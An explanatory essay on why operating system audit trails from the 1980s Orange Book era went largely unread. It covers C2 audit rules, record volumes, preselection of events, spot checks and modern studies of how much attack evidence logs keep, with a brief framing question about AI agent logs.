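# Why operating system audit trails went unread, and whether AI agent logs will too

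## What is an operating system audit trail, and who was meant to read it?

An operating system audit trail is the time-ordered set of records a computer keeps of security-relevant actions, such as who logged in, which files they opened, and what an administrator changed. Each entry is called an audit record. In the 1980s the US Department of Defense wrote detailed rules for audit trails on computers that many people used at once from separate terminals, where some users were not allowed to see what others had stored.

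The access controls on such a machine can work correctly and still let information out. *Assessing Controlled Access Protection*, Baker's manual for the analysts who checked defence systems, gives the example of Dan Devious, who writes a useful program for travel expenses and hides a few extra lines in it. Those lines copy the mail files of anyone who runs the program into a directory that Dan owns. Nick Naive runs the program without knowing that it copies his mail. The access controls allow this because the program has all of Nick's permissions. A record of which files the program opened, and where it wrote the copies, may be the only evidence left.

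*A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems* (1987), from the National Computer Security Center, which set computer security standards for the US government, lists five goals for the audit mechanism. It should let someone review patterns of access to a file or by a person, reveal repeated attempts to bypass the protections, and reveal any use of privileges beyond a user's normal ones. It should also deter people from trying to bypass the protections, and reassure honest users that the system catches such attempts, or at least that someone can work out the damage afterwards. Deterrence works only if would-be intruders know that the trail exists and that somebody actively uses it.

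### What class C2 asks of a system

The rules appeared in the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (TCSEC, or the Orange Book), first published in August 1983. The Department of Defense (1985) reissued it with a few changes as a departmental standard. Vendors submitted their products for a rating in one of seven classes, from D at the bottom to A1 at the top. Auditing was first required at the third class, C2, because that is the lowest class at which individual accountability is possible, according to *Guidelines for Audit Log Mechanisms in Secure Computer Systems* (Brown, 1987). A C1 system may identify users only as members of a group, so its records might not show which person opened a file.

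C2 mattered well beyond the specialist market. A national policy of July 1987, which Baker reproduces, gave US federal agencies five years to provide C2 protection on every system whose users did not all have the same rights to its classified or sensitive information.

The audit rules rest on an accountability objective with two parts. The system must make it possible to hold individuals to account whenever its security policy is invoked, and an authorised and competent person must be able to reach the accountability information and evaluate it "within a reasonable amount of time and without undue difficulty". The audit trail was therefore meant for a qualified reader, but the criteria didn't specify how long a "reasonable" time was. Brown found no requirement for immediate access, and approved of designs in which somebody first had to carry the tape to another machine. The National Computer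 Security Center recommended that records be available within minutes.

The work of writing and guarding the trail falls to the trusted computing base, which is the whole of the hardware, firmware and software that a system relies on to enforce its security policy. At C2 that amounts to more or less the entire operating system. It must be able to record these events (the everyday examples are mostly Baker's):

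- use of the identification and authentication mechanism, which in practice means logins;
- the introduction of an object (a file, a program, anything that holds information) into a user's address space, the memory that the user's programs can reach, as when someone opens a file or starts a program;
- the deletion of objects, under which Baker also counts closing a file and the end of a program's run;
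- actions of operators, system administrators and security officers, such as adding a user;
- other security-relevant events, such as the use of a privilege or a change to a file's access settings.

The National Computer Security Center adds printed output to the list. The last item is open-ended and seems to have been added later, since Brown quotes the list from the 1983 edition without it.

### One record, field by field

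The guide illustrates its points with a user called John and a file about a nuclear reactor. Suppose that John logs in one morning and a few minutes later tries to open that file, which he has no permission to read. A C2 system with both kinds of event switched on would write two records, roughly like these invented ones:

| Field | Login | Attempt to open the file |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time | 3 March 1988, 09:02:11 | 3 March 1988, 09:14:40 |
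| User | john | john |
| Type of event | login | file open |
| Success or failure | success | failure |
| Name of object | not required | reactor |
| Terminal | terminal 12 | not required |

The date and time put the records in order. They also let a reader merge separate trails, such as one for users and one for operators, if the clocks agree.

The user field holds the unique identifier of the person on whose behalf a program was running, who may not be the person who wrote the program or benefits from it. In the travel-expenses case, the trail would show Nick opening his own mail. Failed logins cause another problem for this field, because people sometimes type their password where the system expects their name. A trail that kept every unrecognised name would therefore collect real passwords. The National Computer Security Center recommends leaving unrecognised names out, though it concedes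 that recording them would make break-in attempts easier to detect. According to Brown, the criteria leave the choice to the vendor.

Event type and outcome should be read together. A failed attempt to open a file means that the protection held, but Brown points out that a run of failures can expose a user who is looking for files that their owners have mistakenly left open to him. The object's name identifies the file. The record must also give the file's security level only from the next class up, B1, so whoever reads "reactor" in a C2 record has to know already that the file is sensitive.

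The criteria require the terminal to be recorded only for logins. To find out where John was sitting when he tried to access the file, a reader has to match the attempt to his login record from twelve minutes earlier. No required field records what was in the file or why John wanted it.

### Able to record, not obliged to

These lists require that a system be able to keep records, not that it actually keep them. Brown, whose report for the Aerospace Corporation was groundwork for the National Computer Security Center's own guidance, writes that the criteria include "only the ability to record such data". If the administrator does not enable a class of events, the system does not record it. Baker also distinguishes a system capable of auditing from one that actually audits. The Center advises against switching off every event, but it even allows a system to offer administrators that choice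 because, it says, audit features exist "merely to provide the capability".

These three sources are hardly independent. Brown wrote under contract to the Center, Baker worked for the same corporation as Brown, and the guide cites an earlier version of Brown's report. Still, the Center used the criteria to evaluate products, so its interpretation was the one that mattered to a vendor seeking a rating. Some passages do suggest a duty to record. Brown says early on that certain actions must always be logged, and the guide's summary says the trail keeps track of all security-relevant events. But the guide's next sentence lets the administrator select events. Since the same documents elsewhere deny a duty to record, these passages are more likely to be loosely drafted.

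The gap makes sense because the criteria rated products. An evaluation team can test whether a recording mechanism works and whether an intruder can tamper with it, but it can't control what a customer does with the machine two years later. According to Baker, the accreditor, the official who approves a particular system for operation, decides which events it must audit. A security officer then configures the system to meet that requirement, either by choosing in advance which events to record (preselection) or by recording broadly and picking out records later by query (post-selection).

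### The reader and the weekly rule

The intended reader was the auditor, whom the guide describes as one person with administrative duties who chooses which events to record, sets the flags that turn recording on, and analyses the resulting trail. At the lower security classes, the system administrator could do this job. This is a weakness because the trail is supposed to cover the administrator's own actions, and the National Computer Security Center recommends giving the two roles to different people.

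The intended reader was not necessarily an expert. Brown assumes that the security officer at an imagined mainframe site will be a member of the administrative staff with little programming experience, and therefore proposes ready-made reports. Producing such reports is a simple case of audit reduction, which is any processing that turns a recorded trail into a smaller one or into a report.

Site rules determined how often this person had to review the trail. The C2 criterion sets no interval, though the class does require the system's manual to explain how to examine the audit files. The guide mentions that the lower classes usually require an administrator to review the trail at some time after the event, but the C2 audit criterion, as Baker reproduces it, contains no such requirement. For contractors who handled classified information, the Department of Defense's *Industrial Security Manual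 for Safeguarding Classified Information* (1984) states that the system security supervisor or a designee "shall review" the audit trails at least weekly. The National Computer Security Center gives the same weekly minimum for trusted systems in general and warns that a week may well be too long, but it uses "should", which its preface reserves for recommendations. A current US defence checklist item, STIG Viewer's *The ISSO must review audit trails periodically based on system documentation recommendations* (2025), sets no interval.

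Under the Department of Defense manual, the supervisor's weekly review is meant to ensure that the system properly records all pertinent activity and that someone has taken appropriate action to correct any anomaly. A supervisor could largely satisfy the first requirement by confirming that the week's records existed and covered the right kinds of event, without examining what any user had done. The second requires judgement, but the rule gives no method for finding an anomaly and does not specify how much of the trail the supervisor has to read, so either a thorough reading or a brief skim would count as a weekly review.

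### Five steps inside one word

Part of the difficulty is that "audit" can mean either recording events or reviewing the records. The guide's glossary defines it as an independent review and examination of records, but the guide's opening pages use "audit process" for recording as well. Brown first uses the word for the machine's examination of each event to decide whether to log it, and two pages later for a person's inspection of the log. At least five steps are involved: recording an action, retaining the record, examining it, recognising that it points to a problem, and acting on the problem. A site can carry out any of these steps and fail at the next.

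The system's settings determine which events the audit trail records. If Nick's administrator had turned off the recording of successful file openings, the trail would not show that anyone had read his mail.

Contractors had to keep their audit trails for one government inspection cycle, while the National Computer Security Center let each site decide how long to keep them. When the storage medium fills up, the guide's options range from halting the machine to abandoning auditing altogether. An intruder who has taken over the operating system can also rewrite a trail stored on an ordinary disk. Brown therefore favoured devices that could write but not read, such as a tape drive with its read head disabled, so that an intruder could not find the incriminating entry.

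Examining audit records means that a person, or a program able to judge them, goes through their contents. Storing or indexing the records does not count. A system can record that somebody opened the audit file, but this is weak evidence that the person read it attentively.

Nick's case shows why it is hard to recognise a problem in the trail. The records would show an authorised user successfully opening his own files while he was logged in and working, and every field would look ordinary. The clue is the combination of a travel-expenses program touching mail, which it has no reason to do, and copies going to someone else's directory. A reader could examine every record from that week and notice nothing wrong. This is presumably why the accountability objective requires a person who is competent as well as authorised.

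At class C2, which federal policy was about to make the ordinary minimum, the criteria left any response entirely to people, so nothing would happen until somebody had read the audit trail and understood it. The criteria required the system itself to respond only from class B3, the second highest. A B3 system had to monitor events that might signal an imminent violation, notify the security administrator immediately when they passed a threshold, and, if they continued, take the least disruptive action that would end them. The National Computer Security Center gave locking the user's terminal as an example.

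## Why does full auditing produce more records than people can read?

Full auditing means recording every event that a system can record, for every user. The size of the trail depends largely on where the recording takes place. To open a file or start another program, a program has to ask the operating system. This request is called a system call, and most audit software records events at that point, as Wetmore (1993) explains in *Paradigms for the Reduction of Audit Trails*. In 4.2 BSD, a version of the Unix operating system, every system call went through one central routine. When auditing was on, this routine started a record, passed the request along, noted the result, and wrote the finished record to the trail.

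This is a good place for a security mechanism because an ordinary program cannot reach a file without going through it. But the trail then lists the steps the computer took, and a user who types one command sets off many of them.

### How one command becomes several records

Wetmore prints three real records from the Basic Security Module, Sun Microsystems' audit package for its version of Unix. A user logged in as frincke ran a small program, cat, to display a file named robin. Unix starts a program in two stages, so the first record shows one of frincke's running processes making a copy of itself, and the second shows the copy becoming cat. The third shows cat opening the file. The three records take up 249 bytes, and all three actions succeeded.

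Displaying a file is one of the simplest commands. An editor also opens temporary and system files and starts supporting programs, and each of these actions can add a record. A compiler, which turns a programmer's code into a program the machine can run, opens every file the code refers to.

Nearly all of these actions succeed, because people mostly open files they are allowed to open. Brown expected successful accesses to make up most of the records on any system, and considered them the most important class for an administrator to be able to control.

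### A day's trail in reader-days

Suppose that 50 users at a site each generate one audit record a second for eight hours. The day's trail then contains 50 × 28,800 = 1.44 million records. A reviewer who spends two seconds on each record can read 14,400 in an eight-hour day, so one day's trail would take that reviewer 100 eight-hour days to read.

US defence rules asked contractors to review their audit trails every week. At two seconds per record, which is already fast for a line of user names, file paths and numeric codes, one person would need 500 working days, or about two years, to read the records from five days of activity. To keep up alone, that person would have to judge each record in a fiftieth of a second.

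The result is proportional to each assumption. If users caused a record only every ten seconds, the site would still need ten full-time readers.

### What real systems recorded

The most detailed figures from the period come from W. Olin Sibert, who described the audit system of SunOS MLS, a high-security version of Sun's Unix, at the *11th National Computer Security Conference* (1988). He collected them from ten workstations and servers used by a group of software developers, who spent most of their time editing text and compiling programs. The first two columns below are his figures. The other two are estimates based on 150 bytes per record, the middle of the range he gives, and two seconds to read each record.

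| Events recorded | Trail per day, all ten machines | Approximate number of records | Time to read them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logins, logouts, administrative and privileged actions | 100 kilobytes | 670 | 22 minutes |
| The same, plus failed operations | 1–2 megabytes | 6,700–13,000 | 4–7 hours |
| Everything, successful or not | 10–30 megabytes | 67,000–200,000 | 37–111 hours |

With all auditing switched on, this small group would have needed between five and fourteen full-time readers. Reading the failed operations alone would have taken one person half the day or more. The remaining successful operations, added in the last step of the table, make up at least four-fifths of the full trail, which also supports Brown's expectation.

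Sibert called his numbers tentative because Sun had not yet shipped the system to customers, and he warned that heavy file use would raise them considerably. His full setting comes to 0.2 to 0.7 records a second per machine over an eight-hour day, so the made-up site's rate is a little high for editing and compiling.

Another estimate is higher. Wetmore cites a figure from Picciotto's *The Design of an Effective Auditing Subsystem* (1987) of up to 135 megabytes per user per day on a Compartmented Mode Workstation, a machine built to handle information of several classifications at once. If those records were as long as Sibert's, one user would produce about 900,000 a day, and reading them would take more than 60 reader-days. The figure is an upper estimate, and Wetmore does not give the workload behind it, so it shows how large a trail could get but is weak evidence about a typical day.

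Recent figures for a single machine are far larger than the 1 to 3 megabytes a day that each of Sibert's ten machines averaged. Researchers now use operating system records to build provenance graphs, maps of how programs, files and network connections affected one another. *DEHYDRATOR* (2025), a paper on storing these graphs, reports that one machine produces more than a gigabyte of records a day. Inam, Goyal and colleagues (2022) cite reported rates of 1 to 33 gigabytes per machine per day, depending on how busy the machine is. The figures are not strictly comparable with Sibert's, because the machines, the work and the record formats all differ, but the smallest modern figure is still more than 300 times his largest.

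### What recording costs the machine

Brown warned that auditing every event could slow a processor significantly. Even deciding whether to record an event takes time, because the system has to look up the settings for that user and that kind of event. A system can avoid the lookup by recording everything, as Control Data's NOS operating system did in its "dayfile", but the site then has to store a very large file and find software that can search it.

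Sibert tested the extreme case with a program that did little except use the file system. With auditing turned on for all events, one machine produced about 20 megabytes of records an hour, or roughly 37 records a second. People could still work on it, but it felt as slow as a machine of the previous generation. With only the minimal set of events audited, he found the slowdown negligible, and he argued that programs that mostly calculate would not slow down at all. He was working under contract to Sun, which had an interest in a favourable result. He also conceded that the effect of auditing depends so heavily on the workload that it almost defies description.

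An audit trail that fills its disk can stop everyone's work, which is worse than slowing the machine. On SunOS MLS, if the audit software could find nowhere to write, the machine held ten records in memory and then blocked all auditable operations until someone fixed the problem. An IBM patent for auditing across a network, *Distributed security auditing subsystem for an operating system*, describes a stricter design in which the whole machine halts when it cannot write a record. Both designs keep users from acting unrecorded.

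An administrator therefore had good practical reasons to record less, whether or not anybody would read the records. In a manual for Trusted Solaris 7, a later Sun system, Oracle tells the owner of a single workstation that the most important task in planning auditing is making sure it does not slow down work.

### Why bigger disks did not help

In the 1980s, storage was a serious limit. According to the IBM patent, which uses a 170-megabyte hard disk as its example, audit records pile up quickly and a small workstation's trail needs attention every day or week. Brown thought a large machine might need its tape or disk changed as often as once an hour, and worried that the operator would be tempted to ignore the changes if they came too often.

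Compression reduces the storage an audit trail needs but not the number of records in it. Audit records repeat the same names and paths, so they compress well, and Sibert could usually reduce a day's 30 megabytes to 7 or 8. At that rate, IBM's 170-megabyte disk would hold about three weeks of the group's full trail. The day's compressed file still contains about 200,000 records, and a person has to expand them before reading.

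Disks then grew much larger. *Trusted Solaris Audit Administration*, part of Oracle's documentation for the same system, suggests setting aside 200 megabytes per workstation as a rule of thumb, though a site might need far more. Wetmore found that records from Sun's Basic Security Module averaged about 90 bytes. At that length, 200 megabytes holds 2.2 million records, or about 154 reader-days. The manual's sample workstation has a disk of about one gigabyte, so 200 megabytes was a modest amount of space even then.

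Disks have grown along with audit trails since 1988, so the storage burden has not changed very much, but people read no faster than they did then. One of Sibert's machines produced 3 megabytes a day, which would have filled a 170-megabyte disk in 57 days. A modern machine at the top of the range that Inam and colleagues cite produces 33 gigabytes a day, which would fill a one-terabyte disk, now an ordinary size, in about 30 days. One person would have needed about 11 hours to read a day's records from the 1988 machine, but would need more than 2,000 working days to read a day's records from the modern one, even assuming a generous 1,000 bytes a record.

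Storage still costs money, and *DEHYDRATOR* describes the cost of keeping provenance graphs centrally as intolerable for companies. A site can buy more disks or use software to store the records in less space, but a person still needs two seconds for each record. A site that can afford to keep everything also has less reason to decide which records matter.

### Why the records are hard to understand

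The two-second assumption also depends on the reader understanding each record at a glance. The third of frincke's records gives the path of the file, the current directory, a permissions code, the owner, the group, three numbers that identify the file and its device, the user's name three times, a process number and a result code. A reader can tell from it that the program cat opened the file robin, but not why frincke wanted to see the file.

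With a more complicated program, even the user's basic action can be hard to find. Wetmore points out that when someone edits a file, the trail fills up with records of the editor's temporary files and helper programs, and the reader has to infer from these that a person changed a document. The logging software wrote a separate record for each event and did not link related ones. On a network, the records may also be spread across machines, because each machine recorded its own users' requests. To list every change to a shared file, an investigator had to check every machine that could write to it.

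Designers could make records shorter, but that tended to make them harder to read. AT&T's audit system wrote only what had changed, so a record might give an abbreviated file name and the identity the user was working under. If the user had switched identities earlier, the reader had to search back through the trail for the record of the switch. Sun's system repeated the full details in every record, which made the trail bulkier but let a reader understand each record on its own.

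Another remedy was to have applications write their own records. An editor could report in one line that frincke had changed a particular file, which would reduce the volume of records and make the user's purpose clearer. But the editor's programmers would have to add audit features, and the site would have to trust the editor to report accurately. A program such as Dan Devious's travel-expenses tool, which secretly copied other people's mail, would not report the theft. System call records catch dishonest programs because they do not rely on a program's own account, but for the same reason they contain little about what anyone intended.

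Modern records have the same weakness. *BPF LSMs + Audit* (Lawler, 2026), a talk by an engineer at the internet company Cloudflare, shows a Linux record from May 2026 that gives the command as a string of more than 150 hexadecimal digits. The decoded command shows a routine system helper starting a service that installs security fixes. Software can decode the digits instantly, but the reader still has to know what the helper is and that it is harmless.

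A huge audit trail can also have gaps. Kimm, Mishra and Sekar caution in *Minding the Gap* that a history reconstructed from audit records may be incomplete or wrong because the system failed to capture some events or left out the context needed to connect them.

### When volume hides the violation

When there is already a suspect, an investigator who knows the user and the day can search for those records and ignore the rest. A full trail is valuable in that situation. Sekar, Kimm and Aich (2024) argue in *EAudit* that the main defence against today's advanced attacks is to detect them afterwards and work out the damage, which requires logs that faithfully capture all activity on each machine. The reader-days calculation applies to routine review, where the reader is looking for trouble that nobody has reported.

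Suppose the one reader at the made-up site examines 14,400 records chosen at random from the day's 1.44 million. The reader has a 1 in 100 chance of seeing any particular record. To notice the theft of Nick Naive's mail, the reader would need to see both the record of Dan's program opening the mail and the record of it writing to Dan's directory. The chance of seeing both is about 1 in 10,000.

A real reader would choose records deliberately rather than at random. Concentrating on failures and unusual hours would improve the odds of catching a clumsy intruder, but it would make Nick's case harder to find. Both records in his case show routine successes, which a hurried reader would skip first.

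Brown imagined an administrator who suspects that someone is about to leak protected information, sets the system to record everything, and then reads each user's records in turn, starting with the least trusted person. He called this the worst case and concluded that the criteria must have assumed that software would shorten the audit trail, although they never mentioned such software.

Near the start of his report, Brown wrote that his major concern about recording was that the "sheer volume of material logged" might make it impossible to detect a security violation, so that a site would never learn of an illegal disclosure. The Department of Defense manual behind the audit rules required procedures for detecting such disclosures. Brown regarded a failure to detect them as a breach of that manual, so on his reading a site could break the policy by recording so much that nobody could find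 the evidence.

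## What is gained and lost by choosing events before they are recorded?

A site that cannot read a full audit trail can shorten it by preselection, in which the administrator decides in advance which events to record. The system keeps no record of the rest. The National Computer Security Center accepted preselection as one way of meeting the C2 audit requirement.

### How the system decides whether to write a record

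Brown describes a simple design in which the operating system keeps a table for each user. The table has two bits for every kind of event, one for success and one for failure. Suppose that John tries to open the file named reactor, which he has no permission to read:

1. When John typed his name to log in, the system loaded his table into memory.
2. His program now asks the operating system to open reactor. The system checks his permissions and refuses.
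3. The code that handles file openings calls an audit routine and passes on the kind of event and the outcome.
4. The routine looks up the failure bit for file openings in John's table.
5. If the bit is 1, the routine writes an audit record. If it is 0, John still gets his refusal, but the trail shows nothing.

With two bits for each kind of event, the system can record nothing, only successes, only failures, or both. Brown thought few sites would want only successes. The system keeps the table in memory so that lookup is fast.

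*Security Audit Trails* (Margulies, 1984) sets out much the same procedure for Multics, a time-sharing operating system whose developers wanted it to meet the B2 requirements. Both people and projects have settings, and the system records an event if either's settings require it. It also records a small class of especially important events regardless of the settings.

Ordinary users should not be able to find out which of their actions the system records. Brown conceded that someone might still find out by timing an operation, since it takes slightly longer when the system writes a record.

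### Four grounds for selection

According to Brown, an administrator can choose events by type, user, object, an attribute of the object, or any combination of these. Each of the four criteria would have had a different effect on Dan Devious's travel-expenses program, which copied Nick Naive's mail while Nick was running it.

Administrators who select by type choose classes of events, such as failed accesses, changes to permissions, or privileged operations. Margulies rejected letting them pick any combination of individual events because the table would be large and hard to manage. In his design, administrators choose whether to record only changes to a file's access rights, all changes to files, or reads as well. At the middle setting, the trail would show the program writing a copy into Dan's directory but would not show it reading Nick's mail.

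An administrator who selects events by user can record everything that less trusted people do and only the failed actions of everyone else. This would work badly against Dan because the program ran with Nick's identity. Even a complete record of Dan's own actions would not include the theft.

Selection by object records every access to a particular file, whoever makes it. Brown suggests selecting critical files, such as the audit trail itself or the list of registered users, and excluding common program libraries. He also wants a single rule to cover a whole directory, including files created later. A rule for the mail directories would have recorded the theft, along with every ordinary reading of mail.

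The most important attribute is the security level. An administrator might record every access to files classified secret or above, which would protect Nick only if his mail were classified. Systems must offer selection by level from class B1 up, while a C2 system only has to offer selection by user.

### A present-day rule set

FreeBSD, a free version of Unix, still uses preselection, with a record format that Sun defined for its Basic Security Module. The default settings fit into seven lines, which the manual page at man.bsd.lv reproduces:

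| Line | What it does |
|---|---|
| `dir:/var/audit` | Stores the trail in this directory |
| `flags:lo,aa` | Records logins and logouts (`lo`) and authentication and authorisation events (`aa`), whether they succeed or fail |
| `minfree:5` | Sets the minimum free disk space at 5% |
| `naflags:lo,aa` | Records the same classes when the system cannot tie the event to a known user, as with a bad password |
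| `policy:cnt,argv` | Lets work continue if the storage fills up (`cnt`), and adds the full command line to any record of a program starting (`argv`) |
| `filesz:2M` | Starts a new file when the current one reaches about 2 megabytes |
| `expire-after:10M` | Deletes old files once the trail exceeds 10 megabytes |

Only the two lines with "flags" in their names determine which events are recorded. Neither covers opening files or starting programs, so the request for command lines has no effect until an administrator adds `ex`, the class for program starts. With these settings, Dan's program could copy mail all day without leaving a record.

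An administrator can narrow an event class with a prefix. According to FreeBSD's *Security Event Auditing*, a plus sign selects only successes, a minus sign only failures, and a caret excludes events. The setting `lo,+ex` therefore records all logins and every program that starts successfully. Brown thought a successes-only choice unlikely, but the documentation now uses one, `+ex`, as an ordinary example.

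A second file holds exceptions for individual users. One example in the manual page *audit user.5* is `jdoe:-fc,ad:+fw`. For the user jdoe, the system always records failed attempts to create files and all administrative events, and it never records successful writes to files. The system reads these rules at login, so if an administrator becomes suspicious of jdoe during a session and changes the rules, the change has no effect until jdoe logs in again.

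An administrator can also select everything, but FreeBSD warns that the class `all` can produce a great deal of data extremely fast. At a gigabyte a day, a modest rate for a modern machine, the default limit of 10 megabytes would hold about 14 minutes of activity. Even then the trail would have gaps, because some system calls produce no audit record or an incomplete one. Watson, who wrote FreeBSD's manual page on the audit system, lists this as a known bug.

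Many administrators presumably keep the default settings, so the vendor chooses the events for them. A vendor may also limit the choice by selling some logs only with a more expensive licence.

### A loss that nobody can measure

The alternative is post-selection, in which staff query a broad trail afterwards. The National Computer Security Center compared the two in 1987. It said preselection might perform better, because the system does not write every event, while post-selection might slow the machine, because the trail could become very large. But post-selection keeps information that later turns out to be useful. Preselection may omit it, because it is very hard to predict which events will matter, and the potential loss from leaving one out is "impossible to determine".

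Sibert's tests on Sun workstations showed that selecting events in advance improves performance, though the size of the gain depends on the workload. Nearly thirty years after the Center's guide, storage and speed were still reasons to select events on Windows. *Malicious Behavior Detection using Windows Audit Logs* (2015) reports that turning on every kind of logging would give the best coverage but would quickly overwhelm ordinary storage and noticeably slow the machines. The paper's selected settings had a negligible effect on memory and computation.

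A shorter trail also reveals less if somebody steals it. Brown warned that an intruder who read the whole trail carefully could infer highly sensitive information from records that meant little individually. Preselection keeps some of that information from accumulating.

The loss is harder to assess because a missing record has two possible explanations. If the trail contains no record of anybody opening Nick's mail, either nobody opened it or the system was not recording successful openings. The settings show the administrator which kinds of event the system ignored, but not whether any of those events took place. If the site later discovered that the travel-expenses program had been copying people's mail, it would want a list of those affected. Without records of successful openings, it would have to treat everyone who might have run the program as a victim.

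A mistake in post-selection is easier to correct than one in pre-selection, because the investigator can write a better query as long as the site still has the trail. The National Computer Security Center seems to have recognised that no list drawn up in advance would be complete, since its glossary says that auditable events should include those that "might prove to be security-relevant at a later time". It required some form of selection because analysing a total trail would be difficult and slow, but it still let the designer decide whether to select events before or after recording them.

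### Spot checks

Selection can also be random. Brown proposed dividing a site's users into ten groups and recording everything each group did on one randomly chosen day every two weeks, without warning. He noted that commercial auditors commonly checked paper records this way. He thought the scheme would reduce the size of the audit trail while giving some assurance that the site would eventually catch a perpetrator.

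Suppose that a fortnight has ten working days. A user who breaks the rules once has a 1 in 10 chance of doing it on a recorded day. If he does it once in each of ten fortnights, the probability that he avoids the recorded day every time is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%. The probability that the trail contains at least one of his ten violations is therefore:

1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 65%

If a user commits one violation each fortnight, the probability that the trail has recorded at least one reaches 90% after 22 fortnights, or about ten months. If he instead commits ten violations in a single fortnight, one each working day, the trail is certain to contain one of them, because his group is recorded on one working day in every fortnight. Spot checks are therefore good at exposing repeated violations, but they miss a single theft nine times out of ten.

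These are only the probabilities that a record exists, and somebody still has to read it. At the made-up site, 50 users produce 1.44 million records a day. Recording one group of five users each day cuts that to 144,000. The site's one reader can manage 14,400, a tenth of those, so the chance that any particular event is both recorded and read is a tenth of a tenth, or 1 in 100. Reading 14,400 records at random from the full trail would give the same chance. By this measure, the spot check saves storage and processor time but does not help the reader.

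Spot checks do help when a violation shows up only in a combination of records. The reader needs to see two records to notice the theft of Nick's mail. The chance of seeing both rises from about 1 in 10,000 with the full trail to about 1 in 1,000 with spot checks. This is because the system records either both or neither, and on the days when it records them, the reader has far fewer records to get through.

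Random selection also lets a site estimate how many violations took place, an advantage Brown does not mention. If a year of spot checks reveals three violations, and each had a 1 in 10 chance of falling on a recorded day, the site can estimate that there were about 30. The estimate is rough and assumes that the reader recognised every recorded violation, but a site that never records successful file openings cannot even roughly estimate how many it missed. The same reasoning applies to any random sample of activity, including AI agents' runs.

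The scheme depends on users not knowing which day is theirs. A user who could detect the recording, perhaps by timing his file operations, would know after his group's day that he was safe until the next fortnight. The administrator could prevent this by drawing lots every morning, with each group having a 1 in 10 chance of being recorded. The number of records would then vary much more from day to day, and if the ten draws were independent, about 35% of days would have no recorded group.

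### Recording only failures

The most tempting rule is to record only the requests the system refused. They look more suspicious than granted requests, and they are relatively rare, so leaving out the rest removes most of the trail's volume.

Multics had long worked this way. In 1984 Margulies found that its two innermost layers kept trails of denied accesses, and that the developers would have to record successful accesses too to meet the new criteria.

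Records of failures can show an outsider guessing passwords or a user trying one forbidden file after another. But when an authorised person misuses a system, it grants every request. A clerk who looks up a neighbour's file, or an administrator who copies a customer database before resigning, may never cause a failure. An intruder with a stolen password looks the same, because the system treats him as the password's owner. Dan's program also succeeded at every step. Someone could read a complete trail of failures and find none of these people in it.

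Not every failed access is suspicious, either. When a Multics program needed another piece of code, a system component searched for it, skipping any copies the user had no right to open. Margulies considered it wrong to log a security violation for each skipped copy, and his design turned off failure recording during these searches.

Recent advice still favours recording failures. *Security audit logging in microservice-based systems* (2021), a survey of applications built from many small cooperating services, recommends a baseline list of events to record. The list includes both successful and failed logins, but only failures for access control. It also includes the "use of higher-risk functionality", which could capture some misuse by authorised people if the site defines the term broadly. Ordinary, permitted access to read a sensitive record would probably not qualify.

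### Do rule sets capture known attacks?

Uetz, Hemminghaus and colleagues (2021), in *Reproducible and Adaptable Log Data Generation for Sound Cybersecurity Experiments*, scripted a nine-step espionage attack on a simulated company network. They ran it 20 times with Windows' default logging and 20 times with a recommended configuration, which mainly added Microsoft's Sysmon recorder and detailed records of PowerShell commands. To detect the attack, they used a set of public rules called Sigma to search the Windows logs and a network monitor called Suricata to watch the traffic. They counted a step as detected if it caused at least one genuine alert.

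| Attack step | Alerts, default logging | Alerts, recommended logging |
|---|---|---|
| Scan and exploit the web server | about 124 | about 124 |
| Send an email with malware | 2 | 2 |
| Open the attachment | about 6 | about 6 |
| Capture the screen | 0 | 0 |
| Collect stored credentials | 0 | 1 |
| Search the network and download files | 0 | 0 |
| Download a custom backdoor | 3 | 7 |
| Make the backdoor start automatically | 0 | 2 |
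| Run the backdoor | 0 | 0 |

In every run, the software detected four of the nine steps with the default settings and six with the recommended ones. With the defaults, all the alerts came from the network monitor. The logging settings did not affect that monitor, so the extra alerts in the last column must have come from the Windows logs. The logs therefore exposed three steps with the recommended settings and none with the defaults.

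The software missed the download of the documents, which was the purpose of the attack, with both configurations. The intruder was by then using a domain administrator's stolen credentials, so the system would also have treated this misuse as authorised. The experiment covers only one attack and does not show whether the logs lacked the necessary records or the rules failed to recognise them. The researchers discarded false alerts before counting, so the results do not show how much extra work the recommended settings would have created for a reader.

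Choosing which fields to keep in a record is another form of preselection. Holeman, Hastings and Vaidyan (2026), in *Beyond Collection*, tested three widely used logging standards, which specify the fields a record must contain. They broke into 50 vulnerable Linux services with known exploits, identified the traces each attack left in the raw data, and checked which traces remained after conversion to the required fields. The best standard preserved 63% of the traces and the worst 57%.

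They then looked for strong evidence of three stages: the break-in, the running of the attacker's commands, and the connection back to the attacker. All three standards gave the same results. Evidence of the break-in remained in 13 of the 50 cases, evidence of the commands in 38, and evidence of the connection in 45. Only 10 cases had strong evidence of all three.

Much of the loss came from leaving out the body of POST requests, where browsers usually send the contents of a submitted form. None of the three standards requires or recommends keeping it, and its absence hid the break-in in 27 of the 40 attacks on web services. Holeman and colleagues attribute the omission to concerns about privacy and storage, which are reasonable, since forms often contain passwords and personal details. A site can add the missing data through optional fields, so the results describe the minimum that each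 standard requires. The attacks were also easier to see than real ones might be, because they made no attempt at stealth and the test machines had no ordinary users.

The recording software limits what any rule set can capture. *Attack Effect Model based Malicious Behavior Detection* (2025) lists 85 things worth monitoring, based on reports of real attacks. Auditd, the usual Linux audit tool, covers 49% of them, and Auditbeat, Elastic's adaptation of it for security work, covers 75%. The researchers' own method covers 83.5%, but they also compiled the list, so the comparison may favour it. The gap between the two existing tools is better evidence. It suggests that a Linux administrator who turns on everything Auditd offers may still miss about half of what an investigator would want.

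Cars have a similar gap. *From ECU to VSOC* (2025) compares 53 known attacks on the diagnostic interface used by garages with the security events defined by AUTOSAR, a software standard for vehicles. A manufacturer that recorded all the relevant events would fully log 20 of the attacks and partly log another 10.

None of these studies used the audit rules of a 1980s system, and they measure different things, so their percentages can't be meaningfully averaged. But they all support the National Computer Security Center's warning about prediction. Even with decades of past attacks to learn from, specialists who listed the important events or fields left out evidence of many known attacks.

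### Is a shorter trail more likely to be read?

Defenders of preselection can reply that a complete trail is worth little if nobody reads it, and that someone might read a short one. Sibert's figures make this plausible. A security officer with other duties could have read his group's minimal trail, which would have taken about 22 minutes a day, but not the full one, which would have taken at least 37 hours.

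This shows only that someone could have read the short trail. Brown and the National Computer Security Center both base their arguments on the size of the trail rather than on counts of how often administrators opened short or long trails. A short trail may also discourage reading. An administrator who finds nothing but routine logins for months has little reason to keep looking, and under FreeBSD's default settings the trail would contain mostly routine logins.

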